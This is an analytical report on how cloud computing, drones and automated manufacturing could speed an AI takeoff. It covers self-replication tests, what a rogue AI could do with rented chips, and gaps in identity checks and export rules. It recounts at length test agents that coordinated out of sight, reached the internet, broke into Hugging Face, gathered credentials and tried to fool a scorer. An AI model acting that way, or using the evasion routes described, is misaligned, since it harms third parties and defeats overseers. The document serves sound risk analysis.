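# Cloud computing, networked sensors, drones and automated manufacturing as infrastructure for an AI takeoff

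## What a takeoff would need from existing infrastructure

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether such a period will come and how long it would last. Much of the disagreement is about how hard the remaining research problems are and how much of the research AI systems could do. But an AI that became able to improve itself, or to act on its own, would also need computing power, data and some way to act on the physical world, and a good deal of this already exists. Companies rent out computers by the hour. Drones, laboratory robots and factory machines take commands over networks, and online services accept orders that no person checks. Whether this equipment would make a takeoff faster, or harder to stop, is a narrower question than whether a takeoff will happen, and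 it is easier to study because people can count the equipment.

### Ability and effect

Much of the vocabulary for describing takeoffs comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses an earlier starting point, when AI systems still fall well short of a human worker. He measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. The two definitions can give very different lengths for the same takeoff, so calling one "fast" is not very informative without stating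 its start and end points.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a fast takeoff could follow the earlier trend in AI ability, leave several companies level with one another, and be driven by something other than AI systems improving AI systems.

The most important distinction for infrastructure is between how fast AI improves and how fast its impact on the world grows. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* call these capability takeoff and impact takeoff. Either can be faster than the other. An AI that designs drugs better than any chemist would change few lives if trials and licences still took as long as before. Alternatively, rules might keep capable systems out of most industries for years. If those rules were then lifted, or an AI got round them, the effects would arrive very quickly.

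AI researchers seem to expect a long gap between machines being able to do all human work and machines actually doing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, cites a large 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates themselves are unreliable, since other forecasting methods give dates at least a decade earlier and the wording of such questions can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, but wording effects of that size hardly explain a 69-year gap. Respondents apparently thought it would still take generations for sufficiently able machines to take over the work. If much of the necessary equipment is already in place and already automated, that transition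 could be shorter.

### Three ways AI could speed its own progress

A feedback loop is a process whose output speeds up the process itself. Most are weak. *Superintelligence 6* gives a toy example in which Google makes finding things on the internet 10% faster. Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, so the company saves 0.05% of its time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff relies on what happens after what he called crossover, the point past which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work.

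*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines how near that point is. Several of its 22 authors work at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to automate AI research. The paper distinguishes three feedback loops: better software, better chip designs (hardware quality), and more chips (hardware quantity).

The software loop depends least on physical infrastructure. AI systems find more efficient ways to train and run AI, and the improved systems return to the same problem almost at once. The loop needs data and compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. A leading AI developer now employs thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, the compute of one such developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

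Whether this workforce would set off an explosion depends on a race between two trends: the growing supply of research labour, and the growing difficulty of the discoveries that remain. Chan and colleagues express the balance as a number *r*, the returns to research effort, which applies once AI does all the research:

- If *r* is below 1, difficulty wins and progress fades.
- If *r* equals 1, progress continues at a constant rate.
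- If *r* is above 1, each round of progress comes faster than the last, for as long as *r* stays there.

Central estimates of *r* from Ho and Whitfill's work on three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a large "if". The estimates rest on limited data. Large training runs can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Researchers also need compute for experiments as well as for thinking. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion. So even the loop with the fewest physical needs may depend on who has the data centres.

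In the chip-design loop, AI systems design chips that do more computation for the same money or power, and the new chips run more and better AI. A milder version has existed for decades, since better chips already run better chip-design tools. This loop needs design software, test equipment and a factory that can make the new design. The chip-production loop needs far more, including chip plants, the machines inside them, materials, power stations and building crews. A single chip plant costs billions of dollars. Chan and colleagues say that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, so they expect the software loop to matter first. General-purpose robots could shorten those cycles if they did the building work and also built more robots, though estimates of how fast they could multiply vary widely.

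All three depend on money. More capable AI earns more, and according to the slides on Davidson's framework, those earnings attract investment that pays for the next system.

### From overhangs to automated infrastructure

Bostrom had a simple formula for the speed of a takeoff:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The feedback loops increase optimization power, and existing resources can lower recalcitrance. For example, Bostrom suggested that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware, and that an AI that reads quickly might take in the whole internet.

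Capacity that already exists and that a new AI could use at once is usually called an overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the computing version as a situation in which the world already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when the software for one arrives, so a great many will probably follow soon after the first. Carlsmith treats this as a takeoff that can be fast without a feedback loop. It is a single jump, and its size depends on when it happens, because more progress in hardware leaves a larger overhang, as the reading group guide *Superintelligence 27* notes.

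A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks why a human-level AI would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to becoming human-level, and why its developers would not already be using a lot of hardware if it is cheap and helpful. The commenter looks right about the reading. Developers have trained their systems on internet data for years, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. The objection is only half right about hardware. Developers do buy chips on an enormous scale, but they can switch chips that now train models or answer customers to running AI researchers, which is where the figure of millions comes from.

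The objection is weakest against an overhang in actuation, the ability to cause physical effects through machines or through people who carry out instructions. Bostrom's two examples leave out this kind of overhang. Training a better model uses up text and ties up chips, but it does not use up the drones, laboratory robots and delivery services that supply actuation. A weak AI can make little use of a robotic laboratory, and the laboratory remains available when a stronger AI is developed.

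Carlsmith's report considers AI systems that pursue objectives their makers did not intend, and that seek power because power helps with almost any objective. He lists factories, laboratories, weapons, drones, vehicles and electrical grids among the things that could help such a system, and judges that automated infrastructure "seems much easier" for it to control than infrastructure that needs human labour. He singles out general-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing because whoever controls them can make other things.

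Carlsmith makes this point in two sentences of a long report, hedges it with "other things equal", and does not spell out his reasoning. Presumably, it is that a worker can refuse, ask why, or call the police, while a machine that accepts any valid command does none of this. Still, people are not a complete barrier, and the first way Carlsmith lists that an AI might get human labour is to pay for it.

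Neither author sets out an infrastructure argument step by step. Put together from their pieces, it runs like this:

1. The capacity already exists, in amounts large enough to matter.
2. Software can reach it.
3. An AI could operate it without human consent.
4. Its use would feed the further growth of AI, or add to an AI's power.
5. People could not withdraw it in time.

If all five conditions hold for a piece of infrastructure, it makes a loss of control more dangerous and harder to reverse. A loss of control here means that an AI system operates outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. The weaker conclusion that existing infrastructure can speed up a takeoff does not require all five conditions. For example, a company that wants a faster takeoff will willingly let its AI use the company's data centre, and this can speed up the takeoff even if people could withdraw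 access at any time. Discussions often confuse the two conclusions, but evidence for the weaker one does little to support the stronger one.

### The case against

Sceptics can grant that the equipment exists and that much of it is on a network, and still doubt that an AI could control it. Unauthorised access does happen, as when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools) broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. But running a supply chain against its owners' wishes is a good deal harder than breaking into a computer. An intruder who gets into a factory's computers does not thereby acquire raw materials, spare parts or the knowledge to fix a production line that keeps jamming. Manufacturing on any scale also needs premises, deliveries and electricity that people will notice. Carlsmith himself insists that the move from seeking power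 to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial". Whether a break-in works depends on the defences in place at the time, and the rest of the world will also be advancing, with capable AI of its own.

Physical work is also slow, and thinking faster does not always help. The forum post *Limiting factors to predict AI take off speed* imagines an AI that has learned all of chemistry and wants to build lethal nanobots. Their stability depends on the exact ratio of carbon to calcium in human cell membranes, which nobody has measured accurately enough, so the AI has to ask humans to measure it. The example is fanciful, but ordinary science has the same problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but expect much less acceleration in drug development and high-energy physics,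 where experiments are slow or expensive, than in mathematics. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* allows that some kinds of progress may have to wait until physical production has begun to grow explosively, because they need experimental infrastructure that does not yet exist.

Defenders use the same networks. The company that owns a data centre can see what runs on it and can cut the power. Chan and colleagues think that in largely digital fields such as computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. Carlsmith expects a world with misaligned AI to have much better tools for detecting and constraining AI than existed in 2021, including some that are AI systems.

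These objections seriously weaken any scenario in which an AI seizes the world's factories and builds an army within days. They are weaker against the software loop, which hardly depends on factories. Slowness is a problem for people too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that technological change ten times as fast would be like living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In 2020, a key meeting on authorising the first Covid vaccine in the United States took place almost a month after the trial results were out, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. People who have to agree before an AI is shut down may also be slow to act. Carlsmith's example of a hard case is an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, so there may be no single system to switch off.

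### Five questions for each case

This is hard to settle for infrastructure in general, because a rented server and a chip plant have little in common beyond a network connection, and the argument can hold for one but not the other. Five questions help assess it case by case.

1. **What does it supply: data, compute or actuation?** A camera network supplies data and a cloud provider compute, while a drone supplies actuation and some data as well. The answer also shows which of the three feedback loops, if any, the infrastructure could speed up.
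2. **How much of it exists?** The number that counts is what an AI could actually get hold of. Chips that other customers have booked for the next two years are not much of an overhang.
3. **Who can use it without a person's approval?** An account holder may need no approval, an intruder may get round it, and some services ask for none from anybody. Here "who" includes AI agents.
4. **What still needs people?** Someone may have to load the samples, replace the worn part, or sign for the delivery. Such work limits speed. It also gives a person the chance to notice that something is wrong, unless the AI can hire somebody who does not ask.
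5. **How fast can it be withdrawn?** The answer depends on who holds the switch, on whether they would know that they needed to use it, and on what else would stop working if they did. A shutdown that takes a day is quick against an AI that needs months to build a factory, and very slow against one that needs an hour to copy itself elsewhere.

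## Cloud computing: how much computing power an AI could obtain

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. In its most basic form, infrastructure as a service, the provider supplies processing, storage and networks, and customers run whatever software they like on them. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the best-known providers. A customer opens an account, enters payment details and requests a machine, either through a web page or with a program. The provider's software then starts an available machine and begins charging for it, usually within minutes. Nobody at the provider needs to read the request if the order is small.

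An AI agent that can use a web browser or write a short program could in principle rent cloud computing too. This would give it compute, the main physical input to the software feedback loop. Human technicians still replace failed parts, but they do so for every customer and have little reason to ask who is renting. The rental process is therefore not much of an obstacle. The harder question is how much compute an AI could rent, and whether that would be enough to do anything important.

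### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, counts computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. The conversion uses each chip's top speed at one kind of arithmetic, so it only roughly matches performance on real work. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), Epoch's count passed 15 million by January 2026, and those chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total nearer 20 million.

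Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. China's share is about 11% according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch's data but measures shares by electrical power.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, in H100-equivalents: OpenAI 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Some of these estimates are loose. DeepMind's figure, for example,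 could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Epoch does not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

The five add up to about 6 million, a little under a third of a world total of 20 million. Many of the other AI chips are already serving cloud customers or running other AI products, and Epoch's totals do not show how many a new customer could rent immediately.

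The leading developers have still rented much more. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in two years, mostly through rented machines, and in 2025 it used roughly half of it for research and training. An AI would need its own cloud account only to get computing power that nobody intended it to have.

### Testing whether an AI could copy itself

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has the most systematic evidence on this. The institute is a government body that tests leading AI models, and in April 2025 it released a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests concern self-replication, in which an AI copies itself to other computers and runs there without help. Nobody has to watch a model do the whole thing in order to study it, because the institute split the process into the skills it would require. In general terms there are four:

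- obtaining the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model and that anyone who holds it can run
- obtaining compute, and the money to pay for it
- copying the model onto the new machines and getting it to run
- keeping access to those machines afterwards

RepliBench's tasks include buying computing time from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require, both in simplified form. It has 20 evaluations, and the institute tracks progress over time on 11 of them. The institute normally has each model attempt each task ten times.

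The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across the 11. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models did best at obtaining compute and money, and had difficulty copying a model onto the new machines and keeping their access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces the institute's results for two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which show a similar pattern of high scores on obtaining compute and mixed scores elsewhere. This is a problem for any plan to stop an AI when it tries to rent compute, because models already do that step well.

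A 60% success rate across separate tasks does not translate directly into a 60% chance of self-replication, because a real attempt has to get through every stage in order. If there were four stages and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. If it could make ten independent attempts, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because failures on a real cloud are not independent. A provider that catches one attempt may freeze the account and look for similar attempts, and a model that cannot manage a stage at all will fail it every time. The average score is therefore of little use by itself, and how many times an AI could fail before somebody noticed matters more.

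The UK AI Security Institute cautions that its tasks are simpler than the real actions and that success on them does not guarantee success in the real world. It considered the models it had tested unlikely to replicate themselves outside a test, where they would also have to stay undetected.

Those scores are now more than a year old, and the later evidence is patchy. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a June study on detecting a loss of control from public information, states that current agents still cannot replicate fully on their own using publicly available techniques, but it cites the institute's 2025 work for this claim and adds no newer evidence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from May, reports chains of replication across computers in different places, rather than just results on separate tasks. It also notes that a rogue version of one of the most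 capable models would first have to steal or recreate its own weights, and might then need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware.

There is less agreement about whether an AI would try. The institute had seen no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously, but *Signals in the Noise* cites more recent experiments by Potter and colleagues (2026), in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to prevent its deletion. All of these judgements came before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when agents got into real systems, so a statement from 2025 that models are unlikely to manage this deserves little weight.

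### What a million dollars buys

Suppose an AI got through all this and had an account with $1 million to spend. Rental prices depend on the chip, the provider and the length of the contract, so this estimate assumes a round $2.50 an hour for one H100. At half that price, the same money would rent twice as many hours.

$1,000,000 ÷ $2.50 per GPU-hour = 400,000 GPU-hours

The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. The most ambitious thing an AI could do with GPUs is train a more capable successor. We assume that this takes 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a plausible size for a leading model, and that each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That rate is well under the chip's peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

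5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 350 million GPU-hours

The million dollars covers about 0.1% of that. The full run would cost close to $900 million, so an AI that has to rent its chips quietly will not train a frontier model on them. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would use up the same 400,000 hours in about 14 minutes.

Running an existing model takes far less computing power than training one. The number of copies that could run depends on how many chips each one needs. Developers do not usually publish this for their best models, but memory requirements give a rough estimate. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 chips, which in practice means two standard eight-chip servers. A model half that size would fit on one server.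 Much larger models, or ones that hold a lot of text in memory at once, would need more.

| Chips per copy | Copies running for 30 days | Copies running for a year | Cost of one copy for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 69 | about 6 | $14,400 |
| 16 | about 35 | about 3 | $28,800 |
| 64 | about 9 | less than 1 | $115,200 |

The table understates how much work the money would buy, because a server running a language model normally handles many requests at once. If each of the 69 copies in the first row worked on ten tasks at once, they would amount to almost 700 agents. Chan and colleagues' figure of millions of AI researchers per leading developer gives a rough check. For each million researchers that a fleet of OpenAI's size could run, the 555 chips that the money would rent for a month could run about 300.

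For $1 million, a rogue AI could get the work of a few hundred tireless researchers for a month. But they would have no chips left over for experiments, and they would be competing with developers who can run thousands of times as many. Rented compute on this scale therefore seems unlikely to let the AI overtake the companies it escaped from. Its survival is a more realistic worry. One copy on eight chips costs $20 an hour. If its work earned more than that, the AI could pay for its own chips and spend any surplus on another copy.

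An AI would also need model weights to copy. The weights of the most capable models sit on their developers' servers and are difficult to steal, but other developers publish theirs. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so an escaping AI could avoid the theft by running a slightly less advanced model. It is doubtful whether an AI would regard a different model as a copy of itself, but this hardly matters for a human who deliberately releases a replicating agent.

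Larger orders involve dealing with people. Providers generally limit how many of their best chips a new account can start without asking, and a customer who wants tens of thousands has to negotiate a contract. Renting 1% of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost an AI over $30 million a month, and a salesperson would probably want to meet a customer spending that much.

### When software gets ahead of the data centres

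A developer with more than a million chips has a different problem. Its AI might find better software faster than anyone can build the data centres to run the result. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this in a mathematical model of AI research, using a ratio called physical headroom:

physical headroom = compute that the infrastructure can supply ÷ compute that the AI needs

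He measures it at the moment when software progress alone would have produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he treats as broad competence across a chosen set of tasks. He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, and that available compute grows by about 28% a year (a continuous rate of 0.25). In the scenario he uses, software progress speeds itself up only mildly, and getting from AGI to superintelligence would take 11.8 years without physical limits.

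With a headroom of 8, the infrastructure provides enough compute throughout. With a headroom of 2, it becomes the limit somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. With a headroom of 0.75, there is too little compute even for AGI when the software is ready, so AGI and superintelligence both arrive late.

Under his assumptions, compute grows about nineteenfold over 11.8 years. If it starts at 8 times what AGI needs, it reaches about 154 times, well above the 100 required. If it starts at 2 times, it reaches only 38, and building the remaining capacity takes nearly four more years.

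Burtsev presents these values as illustrations, not forecasts, and his growth rate looks low given that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. In his fastest scenario, software alone would get from AGI to superintelligence in less than half a year, and data centres would hardly grow in that time. By the same arithmetic, even a developer with a headroom of 8 would then have designs for a system that it could not run. It would wait about ten years for the capacity at Burtsev's growth rate, or a little under two years if capacity quadrupled every year. Physical limits therefore matter most in the scenarios where software moves fastest, and a takeoff in weeks would need nearly all of its hardware to be in place beforehand.

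This conclusion depends on the factor of 100, which could be wrong because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. Better algorithms reduce the compute required for a given level of ability, and the AI researchers in this scenario would be looking for them. If the factor were 5, a headroom of 8 would be more than enough and there would be no stall. The model cannot settle this, because it takes the requirement as an input. In this part of the model, Burtsev also leaves out the effect of compute on research. A shortage of chips for experiments would slow the discovery of better software as well as its use.

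OpenAI could in theory increase its computing power more than tenfold by taking over every AI chip in the world, but the five leading developers together could grow only about threefold this way. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, these developers may hold a much larger share of the chips within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how quickly the world makes chips. The hardware overhang available to a leading developer is therefore probably shrinking relative to what it already has, even as the total number of chips grows.

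### Identity checks and limits on remote access

Governments might try to deal with an AI renting a few hundred chips by making cloud providers identify their customers. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in 2024. It would have required providers to determine which customers were foreign and keep their names, addresses, payment details and phone numbers, along with the IP address and time of each visit. Providers would also have had to tell the government when they learned that a foreign customer's transaction could lead to the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

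The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, supported the rule's aim but opposed its method. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* objected that a federal privacy law bars providers from handing over such details without a subpoena or other legal process, and that the rule described the AI models so vaguely that it would cover a great many of them. It is unclear whether the department finalised the rule.

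A different rule has been in force since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its main target is China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Earlier BIS guidance had supported this reading. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not itself an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

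A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulations' measure of computing power. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country on the relevant US list, which includes Russia, Iran and North Korea.

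BIS anticipated some obvious ways round this. The limit applies across linked data centres that share resources or workloads, and chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Renting through a middleman does not avoid the limit either. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns suppliers that they may have to investigate their customers' customers. If a data centre cannot or will not identify its customers, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

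The rule may still change. BIS is taking comments until January 2027, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly gives BIS this power, since it had asked Congress for a new law on remote access.

Even if the rule survives intact, it was not designed for an AI renting computers for itself and would do little to prevent it. The rule restricts companies by where they have their headquarters, so an AI using a stolen account or a front company in an unrestricted country would pass. The limit is also too high. Even a restricted company could spend $1 million renting 555 chips for a month and stay well below the 750 that trigger the licence requirement. An AI could also spread copies of itself over several unconnected providers, because separate copies of a model do not have to share workloads.

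Identity checks like those proposed in 2024 are closer to what is needed, because they apply to small customers too. But an AI might be able to pass them. RepliBench tests this skill among others, and models score best at the stage of obtaining compute. The checks also wouldn't stop an AI that used its own developer's account or broke into a legitimate customer's account.

Good records of who paid, from where and when may be most useful once somebody is looking for the AI. A provider can suspend an account within minutes without disturbing other customers, but it has to know which account to suspend, and the records would make that search much shorter. Concentrated ownership would also help, since five companies could search 71% of the world's AI compute between them. The other 29% is still close to 6 million H100-equivalents, and an AI spending $1 million would occupy only about one in every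 ten thousand of them for a month.

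## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so they did not need to rent any. They reached the internet eleven days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Both companies and investigators from two outside research groups have since published detailed accounts, so readers can check fairly closely what the agents used, what they gained and who could have stopped them.

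### From a test to an attack

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents could all install software packages from the same internal store.

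OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting on 7 July. Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other 5% ran on the commercially available GPT-5.6 Sol.

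Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had failed every attempt at 198 of them. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task realised that it could leave notes for other agents in the package store, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Agents had also reached the internet by 8 July. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online and shared them on the message board. Early on 11 July, an agent extracted internal credentials from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and about 700 took part in total. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's systems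 to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. By then it knew that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model or whose, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI worked out that the attack had probably come from its own test, and it said so publicly the next day.

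OpenAI and the outside investigators published fuller accounts on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's report as 37 pages and the outside report as 91. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. A commenter on the report's LessWrong posting called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that given to US air crash investigators.

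Wijk and colleagues could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. That model was one of the two under investigation, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them. The totals for agents and messages rest largely on stored records, so they are probably more reliable than the accounts of what particular agents did.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

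Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the break-in was meant to steal the answers, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same explanation in its first statement on 21 July.

Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. To fool the scorer, they wanted to know how it worked, and they hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would tell them.

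The agents attacked another company for several days to get past this check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it. They could have handed in their flags on the first evening and got full marks.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still lists looking up solutions as a primary driver, though it acknowledges that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag. An agent only looking for an answer can stop when it has one, but an agent trying to make sure that it passes can always find some use for more access. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access because these might be useful to the group. This is roughly what one would expect from Carlsmith's argument that power helps with almost any objective. The objective here was a test score, though, and the published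 accounts give no sign that the agents were trying to escape or preserve themselves. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it.

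### What the shared services supplied

The message board, which was inside OpenAI, was probably the most important piece of infrastructure in the affair. It let agents with separate computing budgets act as though they shared one. For instance, the agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer later assigned work to hundreds of others. It had some of them recruit agents that were nearly out of budget to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results. Capping how much computing each agent can use does little to limit a group that can divide work this way.

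The agents were not especially well organised. They got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause, and never found a general method for fooling the scorer. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

Once they were outside, the agents worked from public services. In its July statement, OpenAI said they had entered four accounts on four services during the incident. They used one account, a customer's workspace at the cloud computing provider Modal, as a relay and base, and another for storage. They also used ordinary free tools, such as sites for sharing text and for taking screenshots of web pages.

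Hugging Face was an unusually exposed target because its business involves accepting files from strangers. Anyone with an account can upload a dataset, and the company's servers process it automatically, without anyone at Hugging Face having to approve it. This makes the service convenient, but it also gave the agents a way to reach the company's internal systems. The agents had more trouble with datasets that require their owners' permission. A few requests succeeded, but other agents never heard back, and Hugging Face rejected some as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. The need for human approval delayed the agents for about a day, until they found a route that did not require it.

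The models behind the attack ran on OpenAI's chips throughout, not on any of these services. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and in the Modal workspace, but they used these machines for searching, copying and passing messages. OpenAI's report does not describe a model running on any of them, or an agent copying model weights out of the company.

This dependence had a visible effect at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had ranked as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think an outside process killed them. Activity on the message board had already dropped a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Some of these seem to have mistaken the lockout for a technical fault and decided to wait until the service recovered.

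### What they took and what they kept

The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and collected credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the reconstruction, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Agents proposed a change to one of its private code repositories, but the change never went into use.

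The agents' administrator access to Hugging Face did not improve their test scores, and the company cancelled the credentials they had taken. No account mentions the agents acquiring money or computers they could keep using afterwards. Such access is in principle very valuable, because Hugging Face supplies software and models to much of the AI industry.

Keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store outlasted the attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found them and used them to regain administrator access to the store. Agents had also been leaving each other messages there since May, during training. OpenAI wiped and rebuilt the store on 6 July for other reasons, but within about two days agents had set up a new message board by a different method. OpenAI had trained the experimental model while the old board existed, and believes that training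 rewarded this kind of unofficial collaboration, a tendency that wiping the store did not reduce.

### How long it took to stop them

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The main ones appear in OpenAI's technical report:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
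|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
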